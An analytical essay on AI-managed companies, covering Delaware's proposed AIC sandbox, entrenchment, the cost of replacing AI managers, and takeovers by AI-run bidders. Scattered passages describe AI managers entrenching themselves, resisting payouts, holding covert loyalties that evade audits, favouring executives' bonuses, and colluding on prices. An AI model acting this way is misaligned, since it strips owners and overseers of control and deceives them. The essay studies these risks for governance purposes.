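The member of an AIC may itself be a Delaware corporation. Only organisations could take part in the sandbox, so a person who wanted to own an AIC during the trial would have to do so through an organisation. Suppose the manufacturer whose shares CalSTRS holds put its plants into an AIC. The manufacturer would be the sole member, and its board would have the right to read the records, retrain the AI and order payouts. CalSTRS would have none of these rights, though it could still vote for the manufacturer's directors. Those directors would have their usual legal protection even if they read very little of the records.

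The bill therefore does most for owners who were already in a strong position, such as a founder or a parent company. It might help scattered shareholders indirectly, because their directors could no longer claim that directors had no right to see something. But it would also add another layer between a retired teacher and the plants.

One AIC may not own another, which should keep an AI manager from acting as its own company's owner, but an ordinary Delaware LLC may own an AIC. If Bayern's method of creating an LLC with no members worked in Delaware, such an LLC could in principle become the member of an AIC, and software would then hold the owner's powers as well as the manager's. The committee that admits companies to the sandbox would presumably refuse such an applicant.

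### Who wants the bill

Legislators had not introduced the bill by summer 2026. Cyndie Romer, a state representative, told Spotlight Delaware that they would not consider it until the following year. To pass, the bill needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. The law would expire after three years unless legislators extended it.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue for the AIC in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. They say that AI agents will do business whether or not the law is ready, and that a legal form gives injured people someone to sue. They expect the activity to move offshore, beyond the reach of any court, if there is no such form. In 2023, John Nay argued that several states' laws don't clearly stop an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge.

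Nay is also the chief executive of Norm Ai, which sells software for legal compliance and leads the partnership developing the framework. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that admits companies. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that the proposal's public advocates are the official who would run the scheme and the founder of a firm that helped to design it. The state also has a financial interest, since fees and taxes on companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and each AIC would pay $1,000 a year.

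These conflicts give more reason to worry about outsiders than about owners. Delaware earns its fees by attracting people who form companies, so it has an incentive to offer them strong powers and protection from lawsuits. Customers, suppliers and accident victims do not choose where a company registers. The sandbox does give businesses dealing with an AIC some protection, since the AIC must tell them that it is part of a temporary test and explain how to complain.

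### Whether penalties work on an AI manager

Agency law controls human agents partly through penalties. An agent who betrays the principal may have to give up pay, return profits and pay damages. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that this approach does not work for software, which does not consent to the relationship or fear a lawsuit as a person does. They would use the law to identify problems and solve them by other means. Developers could train AI agents to put the principal's interests first, and the systems that agents connect to could block requests that exceed the agents' authority. For example, a company's bank could reject any payment above $50,000 that a named person had not approved.

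Agency law more easily settles who is liable to outsiders. A principal who gives broad instructions generally has to honour an agent's reasonable choices, even ones she regrets. Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant told only to get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over a $75 one, and probably has the authority to do so. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer about a discount. An owner's company could therefore have to keep an AI manager's promises, leaving her with nobody to sue over them except perhaps the vendor.

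*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which identifiable humans would own and AI agents would run. The owner would give an AI manager a secret digital key, and the law would treat an act as the company's only if it was signed with that key or with a more limited pass issued under it. With these passes, the manager could let one assistant view the network settings and another spend up to $100. Anyone harmed by an act could trace it to the company and its owners.

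Arbel and colleagues think fines would deter the AI as well as the owners, even if the AI could not feel fear. The A-corp would hold the money and computing power that its AI manager needed, and the manager would risk losing them by breaking the law. They also expect competition to eliminate A-corps whose AI agents have conflicting goals. The surviving A-corps would act as if they had one set of goals, generally those of their leading AI managers.

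This prediction is worrying for an owner, because the AI's goals might not be hers. If an AI manager has plans for the company's money, it is easy to deter with a fine, but it also has a reason to resist paying a dividend. An AI that was content for the owner to have the money might care less about losing it to a court, unless it cared about the owner's losses. Arbel and colleagues recognise this conflict in a footnote. An owner whose AI had goals of its own might take all the assets as dividends and close the company. Or, if the business was doing well, she might let the AI spend some of the assets on its own goals, as a kind of salary. This looks like what would be called an agency rent if the manager were human, which the owner accepts because the AI is worth more than it takes.

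The A-corp's owner would need a way to cancel the key, since the law would otherwise keep treating the key holder's acts as the company's. The public registry that Arbel and colleagues propose for checking keys would be a natural place to do this. Arbel and colleagues respond to the worry about gradual disempowerment mainly with political measures. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money, and voters could bar AI from critical industries. These measures might protect people's incomes and their say as citizens, but they would not give an owner any more say over her company.

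### Rights that the owner cannot judge how to use

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, as Desai and Riedl quote it, says that a principal's right of control presupposes an ability to assess the agent's work, give it instructions and end the relationship. Delaware's draft gives the member the legal rights to do these things, but largely assumes that she is able to. She has the right to read every record, but might not recognise a bad decision. She is also allowed to change the AI's training, but if she does not know why the AI keeps expanding, she could easily make the problem worse.

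The rights are still worth having, even though most people cannot audit a company's accounts, because they can hire someone who can. An expert could do much more for the member of an AIC than for a small shareholder, because the member can show the expert everything and then act on the advice. It would matter a great deal whether the expert depended on the same AI model as the manager. Desai and Riedl also want AI agents to explain their actions, including beforehand, so that users can stop a mistake. This would most help an owner whose manager is honest but error-prone, since a dishonest manager could lie in its explanations.

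State officials might notice some problems that the owner missed. They could inspect an AIC's records during the trial and suspend it, but they would be looking for fraud, broken laws and harm to the public. They would probably have no reason to step in if a company lawfully spent all its profits on plants its owner did not want.

An owner needs less understanding of the business to order a payout or close the company than to use her other powers. If she asks for $2 million, she can see whether it arrives. Closing the company is a cruder power, because she has to give up a business that may be doing well, and the AI manager may be the only one who knows what its assets would sell for.

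Applicants to the sandbox would have to swear that they could shut their AI agent down. They would not have to show that they could run the business afterwards, although the owner would have to run it until she named a new manager. The committee could ask for a rehearsal in which the owner's staff ran the company for a week without the AI. If the rehearsal failed, the owner would learn, without losing much, that her right to dismiss the manager was worth little.

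## Whether owners could dismiss an AI manager

Economists call managers entrenched when they have made themselves costly for the owners to dismiss. An AI manager would be entrenched if its company could not go a week without it. Human managers usually have to work at becoming entrenched, but an AI manager might become so without trying.

### How managers make themselves hard to replace

In *Management Entrenchment*, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) argue that managers favour investments that are worth more under them than under anyone else. A secretary does this on a small scale by filing records in a way that nobody else can follow. Their main example is a cash-rich railroad whose chief executive is the best person available to run railroads. He upgrades the railroad, even though shareholders might do better with a dividend, because the more money they have tied up in it, the more they need him.

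Suppose the upgrade costs $100 million and adds $90 million to the company's value under the current manager, but only $60 million under the best replacement. Shareholders lose $10 million compared with receiving the $100 million as a dividend. The board cannot get the money back, and dismissing him now costs $30 million more. He can use this to bargain for higher pay or more freedom. If he gets $10 million worth of either, the shareholders have lost $20 million in all.

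This works only if the investment is hard to reverse. Hiring more workers would not protect the manager, since a successor could fire them, but building a specialised plant that would sell at a heavy loss might. He could also make personal promises to valuable employees and suppliers, so that they trusted him instead of the company. The film-maker Steven Spielberg threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive, left. Shleifer and Vishny think such ties may explain why a company's shares can jump when an executive dies, even though dismissing him would have hurt shareholders because he could have taken his relationships elsewhere.

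The theory does not depend on what managers want, since being hard to replace helps with almost any aim. It therefore fits AI managers better than theories about salaries and prestige do. An AI manager with a long-term goal of its own would have a reason to build plants that only it could run well, and outsiders might mistake this for a taste for growth.

### Rules that protect managers

Some companies openly protect their managers. *What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell, 2009) examines six provisions that do this. One is the staggered board, in which usually only a third of the directors face election each year, so shareholders need two annual meetings to replace a majority. Another is the golden parachute, a large payment to executives who lose their jobs after a takeover.

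Bebchuk and colleagues scored each company from zero to six by counting how many of six provisions that seemed to favour managers it had. Companies with higher scores tended to have lower market values relative to their assets. Between 1990 and 2003, an investor who bought shares in companies with none of the provisions and bet against those with five or six would have earned about 7 percent a year more than standard measures of risk predict. Another 18 provisions that also seemed to favour managers showed no such link.

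Managers of companies with low values may have wanted more protection. Bebchuk and colleagues acknowledged this, but found that high scores in 1990 predicted low values years later even after controlling for 1990 values. Two later studies weaken their case. *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (Amihud, Schmid and Solomon, 2018) studied up to 2,961 firms and found that staggered boards had no significant effect on value after controlling for other differences between firms. *Cleaning Corporate Governance* found an error rate above 80 percent in an older index built from the same list of provisions, and correcting the errors substantially weakened that index's link with returns. *How Do Staggered Boards Affect Shareholder Value?* (2013) supports Bebchuk and colleagues. It used two Delaware court rulings, a few weeks apart, that changed how much protection a staggered board gave, and investors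 seemed to think that more protection made the affected companies worth less.

The harm from protecting managers may depend on how they get that protection and how long they keep it. *What Matters in Governance?* (2017), by Cremers, Masconale and Sepe on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that protections were associated with lower firm value if directors could adopt them alone and with higher value if shareholders had to approve them. *The Lifecycle Effects of Corporate Takeover Defenses* (2021), by Johnson, Karpoff and Yi, found that defences were associated with higher value in young firms and lower value in older ones, because firms rarely remove them. A company's dependence on an AI manager would probably grow as the company aged, without a shareholder vote, so it would resemble the protections associated with lower value in both studies.

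Researchers have also roughly estimated how entrenched human managers are. *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor 2010) estimates that boards act as if replacing a chief executive cost shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributes most of this to entrenchment rather than real cost, and estimates that removing the entrenchment would raise shareholder value by 3 percent. Remesal (2018) puts the cost of replacement at $64 million, or 3.4 percent of a firm's assets.

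### What it would cost to replace an AI manager

Owners could dismiss an AI manager without paying it severance or being sued by it, and it would have no old friends on the board to protect it. The railroad company CSX paid its departing chief executive $8.3 million in 2025, according to *Counting the cost of CEO transition* (Booth, 2026). When Nike changed chief executives in 2024, it also gave five other executives $22 million to stay. Several vendors sell capable AI models, and *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that firms will switch between providers instantly, which would force AI agents to keep competing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that AI agents could also do much of the work of switching, such as converting records and testing connections.

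These arguments are most convincing for small tools that do one job. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* itself makes an exception for knowledge that a customer cannot export. Companies may fit their records, tools, tests and skills to one AI model, according to *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026). *The Memory Wars* (2025) argues that AI memory ties customers down more than ordinary business software does, because it holds strategic knowledge as well as operating data. Over ten years, the manufacturer's AI manager might learn which supplier will rush an order and which machines fail in hot weather. If only the vendor's system stores this, a replacement has to learn it again.

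Owners could reduce this cost before the manager starts work by requiring it to keep its notes in plain language on the company's own computers. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025), which is about consumers, predicts that shared technical standards and a right to move one's data would make switching easier. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) suggests that a firm is less locked in if it builds its own software on rented AI than if it buys a finished product with AI built in.

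A company with no human staff would also have to keep operating while its AI manager was being replaced. Delaware's draft bill would leave the owner to run the business herself during that time. She could keep the old manager working while it trained its successor, but a disloyal manager could leave out the most important information. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to remove limits on military use. Most agencies got six months to switch, according to Tsiphorah Fried of the Hudson Institute. They also had human staff who could work in the meantime.

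The new manager would need to use the company's accounts with banks, marketplaces and suppliers, some of which might refuse to deal with it. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether an account holder may use an AI agent of their own choosing. Such disputes have arisen between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, over shopping agents, and between the Chinese messaging service WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao. If the platform decides, it can block an agent after the user has paid to adapt it, but leaving the decision to the user may expose other people's messages or make fraud harder to detect. Zhang and Xu favour protecting agents that meet standards for security, auditing and the user's authorisation. This would help an owner who wants to change managers, unless the standards were so expensive to meet that only one or two vendors qualified.

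A replacement from the same vendor may share the old manager's faults, as the two agents in Anthropic's shop seem to have done. Changing vendors should help more, unless vendors all train their models in much the same way.

### When dismissal pays

Suppose a fault in the AI manager costs the owners G a year, and there is a probability q that a replacement would not have it. If the improvement would last indefinitely and the owners discount future money at a rate r, dismissal pays when

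qG / r > C,

where C is the cost of switching. As an illustration, suppose the manufacturer's AI manager wastes $10 million a year on unnecessary plants and the discount rate is 8 percent. Switching costs $60 million, made up of $20 million to rebuild records and tools and $40 million in lost business.

| Situation | Present value of expected gain | Gain minus switching cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement certain to be better | $125 million | $65 million |
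| 40% chance that replacement is better | $50 million | −$10 million |
| Replacement certain to be better, but vendor would fix the fault in two years anyway | $18 million | −$42 million |

With a 40 percent chance of improvement, the manager could waste up to $12 million a year before dismissing it was worthwhile. This is not obviously worse than with human managers. By the same arithmetic, a board that acted as if replacing its chief executive cost $200 million would tolerate waste of $16 million a year, or more if it expected the chief executive to retire soon.

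But the $60 million switching cost could change over time. If it rose by $10 million a year as the AI manager learned more and the remaining staff left, it would reach $130 million after seven years. Dismissal would then not be worth the cost, even if the replacement were certain to be better. Better AI could also make switching cheaper, so owners would need to keep checking the cost, for instance by having another vendor's agent run one plant.

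Shleifer and Vishny suggest limiting how much managers can invest, or approving only projects expected to return more than the cost of capital. Either rule would slow an AI manager's spending and give the board time to judge its results, though the company would miss some good projects. They also suggest generous severance pay, so that executives have less reason to entrench themselves. For an AI manager, the equivalent would be a fee the company pays the vendor for ending the contract early. The fee might give the vendor less reason to make its product hard to replace, but it would also make switching more expensive.

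### Who would gain

If dismissing an AI manager would harm owners too much for them to do it, the control they lost might pass to the AI system itself, the company that develops and updates it, or a few people inside the firm, or nobody in particular might gain it.

An AI manager would gain from being hard to dismiss only if it had aims that its position helped it pursue. Records that no other agent can read would be a warning sign of such aims, but an AI without them might also produce such records because they suited the way it worked. The board could order the manager to make its records usable, then ask a rival's agent to work from them. If the manager repeatedly failed this test, it would be a problem whatever its motives.

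The developer has a plainer motive, which is profit. If switching would cost the manufacturer $60 million, the developer could charge nearly $4.8 million a year more than an equally good rival before the manufacturer would save money by leaving. The developer might also learn enough from its customers to compete with them. Dinneen and Vagle (2026) describe this danger in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, an article for the website Lawfare. They point out that a handful of AI developers serve millions of businesses and can usually change their terms without the customer's agreement. For example, Anthropic does not offer its Fable 5 model to customers who insist that it retain none of their data. Anthropic says it needs the data for safety work and does not train models on it.

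Customers would have trouble proving that a developer had misused their information, because only the developer knows what it trains on. American competition law would rarely help them, because it mostly restrains companies from excluding rivals, not from exploiting customers. But Dinneen and Vagle say it is unclear whether any developer is misusing customers' information. Strong competition between developers would reduce the danger, and so would good models that companies could run themselves.

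A developer could also build a secret loyalty into an AI manager. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) defines this as a model covertly advancing a particular party's interests while appearing to work normally. The paper cites a warning by Davidson and colleagues about AI systems secretly loyal to the leaders of institutions. In a company, such a system might serve its maker or the founder while the board believed it served the shareholders.

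An AI manager might favour insiders even if nobody arranged it. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight AI models, each from a different developer, how much a fictional company should invest. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million, and cutting research or marketing would raise that income. The models had instructions to be objective and consider long-term value. Some reported to the chief executive, and others to the board or an outside auditor.

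Models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1 percent of the budget when income was about to fall just short of the target, compared with when it was about to clear the target. The extra cut was 4.3 percent for models reporting to the auditor and 3.5 percent for those reporting to the board. There was no such effect for equipment purchases, which did not affect the bonus. In a follow-up with four models, all reporting to the chief executive, the effect was much larger when the bonus was the chief executive's than when it was another executive's.

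The effect of the reporting line was modest and somewhat uncertain, and most of the models are now well behind the best ones. Still, five of the eight cut significantly more when the chief executive's bonus was at stake, though nobody had told them to help the chief executive. An owner who replaced one of those five with a random pick from the other seven would have had a four in seven chance of getting another that did the same. Having the AI manager report to the board might help, but the executives who wrote its daily instructions could still have more influence over it than directors who met it a few times a year.

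It is also possible that nobody would gain. The manufacturer might keep building plants because its AI manager had learned an old target, the staff who could run the business had left, and every replacement looked too expensive. The developer might earn only its normal fee, and the executives might have no bonus at stake. Shleifer and Vishny note that human managers can waste large sums in pursuit of small private gains, so the owners' losses are a poor guide to how much anyone else receives. Owners who looked only for a culprit could miss this case, and suing the developer or replacing the executives would not help them much.

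## Takeovers as a check on managers, and what changes if the bidders are AI-run

If a company's shareholders cannot afford to dismiss its manager, someone who can may still buy the company. A buyer of the manufacturer could dismiss its AI manager without knowing why it wants more plants or whether anyone benefits from them. But takeovers check managers only if some buyers want companies to serve their owners, which is less certain if AI agents run the buyers too.

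### Why a low share price attracts a buyer

The legal scholar Henry Manne argued in 1965 that takeovers act as a check on managers. As Mitchell explains in *The Value of Corporate Takeovers*, managers who do not maximise profit keep the share price below what it could be, which gives outsiders a reason to buy the company and run it better. Suppose a share is worth $70 under the present managers and $100 under better ones. A bidder who buys every share for $85 and replaces the managers gains $15 a share, and so do the old shareholders. Managers who want to keep their jobs have a reason to raise the share price before anyone bids, so the threat could help shareholders even if takeovers were rare.

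The shareholders also have to be willing to sell. Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, showed why they might not be. Suppose a retired teacher owns 50 shares herself, and a bidder offers $85 a share if a majority of shareholders accept. Her 50 shares will not decide the outcome. If the bid succeeds without her, her shares will be worth $100 each. If it fails, they will be worth $70 each whether or not she accepted. She should therefore refuse, and if all small shareholders reason this way, every bid below $100 fails. A bidder that offers $100 gains nothing on the shares and still has to pay its lawyers and banks.

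A bidder who already owns some of the shares can still profit. If it bought 10 percent of them at $70 and offers $100 for the rest, it makes nothing on the shares it buys in the bid but gains $30 on each share it already had, or $3 per share outstanding. Such a bidder collects a tenth of whatever the bad management was costing, so if a bid costs $2 per share outstanding, managers can waste up to $20 a share before a bid is worthwhile.

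Buying 10 percent quietly is difficult. American investors have to report their trades once they own more than 5 percent of a company, according to course notes by Maloney (2004), and the price may rise once others see somebody buying. Campaigning for better management without buying the company does not avoid the problem either. *Activism and Takeovers* points out that shareholders who do nothing share in whatever the campaigner achieves.

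Grossman and Hart's own solution was for a company's founding documents to deny some of the gain to shareholders who refuse to sell. For example, if a successful bidder could force the remaining shareholders to sell at $85, the teacher could no longer hope for $100. Amihud, Sundaram and Kahan propose a mechanism they describe as closely related to American takeover practice. The problem is also smaller where a few big funds hold much of the company, because a fund whose refusal would make the bid fail cannot rely on other shareholders to make it succeed.

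### Poison pills

Boards can also defend against a takeover with a poison pill, which gives every shareholder except the bidder the right to buy new shares at a large discount once the bidder's stake passes a set threshold. Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $70 each and a bidder buys 15 million. The pill lets the other shareholders buy one new share at $35 for each share they own. If they all do so, there are 185 million shares worth about $54 each. The bidder's stake falls from 15 percent to about 8 percent, and its shares lose about $240 million in value. Few bidders would knowingly trigger this, so in practice a bidder has to win over the board or replace it.

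Under 2 percent of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had an active poison pill at the end of 2025, according to WilmerHale's *2026 M&A Report* (2026). More companies are protected than this figure suggests, because many boards keep a draft pill ready, and 93 percent of S&P 500 boards can issue the kind of shares that let them adopt one without a shareholder vote. *Poison Pills in the Shadow of the Law* (Cremers, Sepe and colleagues, 2026) calls the right to adopt a pill a "shadow pill". A staggered board strengthens the defence because the bidder cannot replace most of the directors quickly. Only 10 percent of S&P 500 companies have a staggered board, but 88 percent of companies that recently went public do.

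Pills can also help shareholders. A board that can block a bid has time to look for a better one and can insist on a higher price. But the same power can protect a board whose company is worth $70 a share when it could be worth $100.

### What takeovers have done for shareholders

Maloney's notes include a table of studies that measured how share prices moved around takeovers, after adjusting for movements in the wider market.

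| Period of takeovers | Gain to target's shareholders | Gain to bidder's shareholders | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–1984 | 31.8% | 1.0% | 7.4% |
| 1971–1982 | 26.9% | −1.5% | 3.7% |
| 1972–1987 | 23.6% | −1.1% | 3.7% |
| 1990–1999 | 20.2% | −0.4% | 3.6% |

Shareholders of the acquired companies received nearly all the gain. Grossman and Hart's reasoning predicts this, although competition between bidders would have the same effect. The combined gain shows that investors expected the two companies to be worth more together, but not necessarily because of better management, since a merger can also save costs or reduce competition.

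Mark Mitchell and Kenneth Lehn tested Manne's idea more directly in 1990 by asking whether companies that made bad acquisitions later became takeover targets. Mitchell's summary covers 1,158 American companies, which made 401 large acquisitions between 1982 and 1986. From a week before an acquisition was announced to eight weeks after, the buyer's share price fell by about 3.4 percent on average if it later faced a hostile bid, and rose by about 3.3 percent if nobody tried to take it over.

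Companies that became targets also sold 41 percent of their acquisitions around the time of a bid or afterwards, compared with 9 percent for other companies. The targets had sold only two acquisitions before bidders appeared. For example, the tyre maker Goodyear bought an oil company for about $800 million in 1983, and its share price fell 10 percent that day. In 1986 the financier James Goldsmith made a hostile bid for Goodyear and said he would sell the oil business. Goodyear defeated the bid by selling much of that business itself, and its share price stayed well above its earlier level.

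This is good evidence that takeover bids reversed some wasteful expansion, the fault that matters most here. It is weaker evidence about companies that waste money slowly by building their own plants, because investors have no single announcement to react to. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a review of the evidence, concludes, however, that hostile takeovers do not meaningfully discipline poor managers.

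### Companies that state laws shielded

If the threat of a takeover improves management, removing the threat should make management worse. In the 1980s, many American states passed laws that let a board stop a hostile buyer, for three to five years, from merging with the company or selling its assets. This made takeovers hard to finance, since buyers often repaid their loans by selling part of the company.

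In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) used the fact that state anti-takeover laws apply based on where a company is incorporated, not where its factories are. For example, they could compare two factories in New York, one owned by a Delaware company and the other by a California company, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. Both factories would face the same local conditions, but the law would affect only the Delaware company's factory. In shielded companies, wages rose by about 1 percent for production workers and about 4 percent for white-collar workers. Productivity fell, and return on capital fell by nearly 1 percent. The companies did not grow, so Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers preferred a quiet life to expanding their companies.

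Giroud and Mueller, in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that anti-takeover laws reduced companies' performance only in industries with weak competition. If the same holds for AI managers, takeovers would matter most for companies that face little competition.

Later researchers doubted that anti-takeover laws had changed much. Catan and Kahan argue in *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes* (2014) that the laws added little to a company's defences, because boards could already use poison pills. In *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (2018), Karpoff and Wittry re-examined nine earlier studies and found that the studies' conclusions changed substantially after accounting for other laws, court rulings and companies' own defences.

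An earlier draft, *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments* (2015), describes problems with Bertrand and Mullainathan's study. They used data from 1976 onward and treated the years before each law as a time of little protection from takeovers. But 38 states had older laws that made hostile bids extremely difficult until the Supreme Court intervened in 1982. Some companies had also lobbied for the new laws, so the laws were not an outside event for them. When Karpoff and Wittry accounted for such problems, the new laws no longer had a statistically significant effect on four of seven measures of company behaviour, including profitability.

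This criticism weakens Manne's argument less than it seems to. Karpoff and Wittry did not have the factory records, so they could not repeat Bertrand and Mullainathan's main tests. They also found lower profitability among companies protected by other takeover laws, including laws that supported poison pills. Protection from takeovers may therefore harm performance, but the laws that Bertrand and Mullainathan chose are a poor way to measure the effect.

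### How rare hostile takeovers are

*Do Takeover Laws Matter?* (Cain, McKeon and Solomon, 2014) reports that 40 percent of completed takeovers of American public companies in 1967 were hostile. From the late 1980s to 2013, the average was below 5 percent. A company's chance of a successful hostile takeover in any one year peaked at 0.52 percent in 1973 and never exceeded about 0.1 percent after 1995. At that rate, a company run by the same manager for ten years has at most about a 1 percent chance of being taken over by a hostile bidder in that time.

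Cain and colleagues found that legal defences alone did not explain the decline. Successful hostile takeovers became less likely after states passed the laws that Bertrand and Mullainathan studied, but more likely after courts and legislators approved poison pills, perhaps because bidders then knew what they had to overcome. Since the 1980s, companies with weaker legal protection from takeovers have tended to have higher market values.

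Hostile and unsolicited deals made up about 7.5 percent of global takeover activity in 2025, down from 11 percent in 2024, according to *Current Developments in Takeover Law and Practice* (Kirman, Goldfeld and Tetelbaum, 2026). The largest was Paramount Skydance's pursuit of Warner Bros. Discovery, whose board had agreed to sell its main businesses to Netflix for $82.7 billion before accepting Paramount's $110 billion for the whole company. The bidders were competing for a valuable company more than trying to replace bad managers, so the percentages overstate how often takeovers discipline managers. In Britain, bidders publicly approached eleven companies between January and July 2026. Three of the bids turned hostile, and none of those had succeeded when White & Case published *The year of the bear hug*.

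Managers have more to fear from activist investors, who buy a small stake and press for changes. More than 400 American companies faced activists' demands in the first half of 2026, according to *M&A and AI Shape Shareholder Activism in 2026* (Stoyanov, 2026). Some activists now target companies they think are adopting AI too slowly, according to *Investor Activists Are Now Targeting Your AI Strategy* (Dixon, Ryan and colleagues, 2026). Shareholder pressure may therefore help put AI managers in charge before anyone knows whether shareholders can control them.

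The threat of a takeover might also affect an AI manager differently. A human executive wants to keep the job, so even a small risk of losing it may improve his conduct. An AI manager that did not care whether it stayed in charge would not respond to the threat, so takeovers would help only when they happened, which is rare. An AI manager whose own plans depended on staying in charge would respond, but not necessarily by serving shareholders. It could advise the board to adopt a poison pill, and directors who relied on its analysis of the bid might agree.

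### A conjecture about AI-run bidders

No market exists in which AI agents run every company and investment fund able to make a large bid, so any account of how one would behave is conjecture. Manne's check on managers would probably survive in such a market if four conditions held. The bidders would have to answer to people who provide their capital and want a return on it. Share prices would have to reflect how well companies are managed. The bidders would have to differ enough to disagree about what a company is worth and to compete for it. And a human would have to be able to refuse them money.

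An AI-run bidder that wanted to control a larger company would make takeovers a weaker check on managers, even if it never lied to its owners. Suppose the manufacturer's shares are worth $100 under the best management. A bidder that wants only returns will pay at most $100. One that also values controlling more plants might pay up to $110, so it can win with a bid of $101. The manufacturer's shareholders do well if they receive cash, but the winning bidder's shareholders have overpaid, and the plants now belong to a company that will keep building more.

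Human bidders have also overpaid, sometimes disastrously, but Mitchell and Lehn's evidence suggests that some of them then became targets. That correction depends on the next bidder wanting returns. If it too wanted size, it might buy the overgrown company and leave it as it was. In Marris's model, fear of a takeover restrains managers who want growth, and it would restrain them less if the likely buyers also wanted growth.

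Takeovers could even favor the managers they are meant to check. A company that pays its spare cash to its owners stays small and is easy to buy, while one that keeps all its cash may become too big for anyone else to afford. Over many takeovers, assets would then tend to pass from managers who serve their owners to managers who do not.

Share prices might also become less informative. In the 1980s investors noticed bad acquisitions early. In Mitchell and Lehn's sample, acquirers' share prices fell by an average of 1.3 percent on the day they announced acquisitions that they later sold, and barely moved for other acquisitions. Those investors were many people with different opinions. If most investors instead asked similar AI models to read reports that AI managers had written, they might all miss the same waste. Suppose they noticed only half of it, so the manufacturer's shares traded at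 $85 instead of $70. A bidder with a 10 percent stake would then gain $1.50 per share outstanding instead of $3, which would not cover the cost of a bid if that were $2 per share.

A bidder that used the same model as the target might not see a problem. If the manufacturer's AI manager overvalues new plants because of its training, a bidder with the same training would probably overvalue them too and find nothing to improve. A bidder whose AI came from another vendor would have a better chance of noticing the waste.

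### Whether AI bidders would compete

Bidders could also hold back from competing with each other. Economists call this tacit collusion when the bidders make no agreement and each learns that restraint is profitable. In experiments, AI agents have done this when setting prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning programs, given only the results of their own decisions, learned to charge more than the competitive price. Fish and colleagues then asked whether language models would do the same without instructions to collude.

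*Sticky Collusion* (2026) used Fish and colleagues' market in a small trial with the model GPT-6-Luna. Two AI-run firms sold competing products, for which the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. In three of five markets, both firms settled near the monopoly price within 23 rounds, and in the other two they stayed above that level. The experimenters then tested the effect of replacing one or both agents in the three colluding markets. Both firms kept to collusive prices in all 30 later rounds with the original agents, in nine of 30 when one agent was new, and in one of 30 when both were. But the new agents began by charging even more, so replacing the original agents did not restore competition.

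The number of competitors matters too. Collusion is harder to sustain with more firms, both in economic theory and in laboratory experiments, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). But many large takeovers have few serious bidders. The contest for Warner Bros. Discovery came down to Paramount and Netflix, and Pfizer's main rival for the drug developer Metsera was Novo Nordisk.

Differences between bidders should also make collusion harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that collusion weakens when some agents are less patient than others, because an impatient agent is more tempted to undercut its rivals. But using models from different vendors might not be enough. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), which studies a market closer to a financial one because both buyers and sellers are AI agents that make offers, finds that groups of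 sellers using different models were sometimes at least as prone to collude as groups using one. Letting agents talk to each other can make collusion more likely. In simulations described in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), some agents agreed to fix prices from the start, although nobody had asked them to cooperate.

Owners could encourage collusion without intending to. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents colluded more steadily after an automatic process rewrote their instructions to increase profit, and that they still did so in unfamiliar markets. A fund that repeatedly adjusts its AI bidder to improve returns might get the same result.

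*Who Leads and Who Collects* cites evidence from a real market, a study of German petrol stations. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. That software was much simpler than a language model.

Applying this to takeovers is conjecture. Petrol stations set prices every day, so each can quickly punish a rival that undercuts it. Companies rarely come up for sale, and a bidder who could make $300 million today may not care how a rival will respond in five years. Collusion therefore seems less likely among occasional bidders than among investment funds that buy companies every year and keep bidding against the same competitors.

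The effect on managers also depends on what the bidders collude about. If two of them would each pay $100 a share for the manufacturer but one held back, the other might get it for $75, provided enough shareholders accepted. The shareholders would lose up to $25 a share, but the buyer would still replace the manager. Takeovers might even become more common, because they would be more profitable. Manne's check would fail if AI-run companies instead learned not to bid for companies that did not bid for them, because no manager would then face a takeover.

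Regulators would find such collusion hard to prove. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) simulated AI bidders selling electricity. In one case the agents bid high but showed no sign of punishing rivals who bid lower, so bids were probably high because the network gave some sellers little competition. An observer who saw only the prices could not have told this from collusion. An absence of takeover bids would be even weaker evidence of collusion, since companies might simply be well run.

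### Who could refuse the money

Investors and lenders can stop a bad bidder without understanding its AI. They only have to compare its returns with what they could earn elsewhere and decline to give it more money. Large bids usually depend on such financing. Paramount, for example, obtained $54 billion in financing commitments from Bank of America, Citigroup and the investment firm Apollo for its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery.

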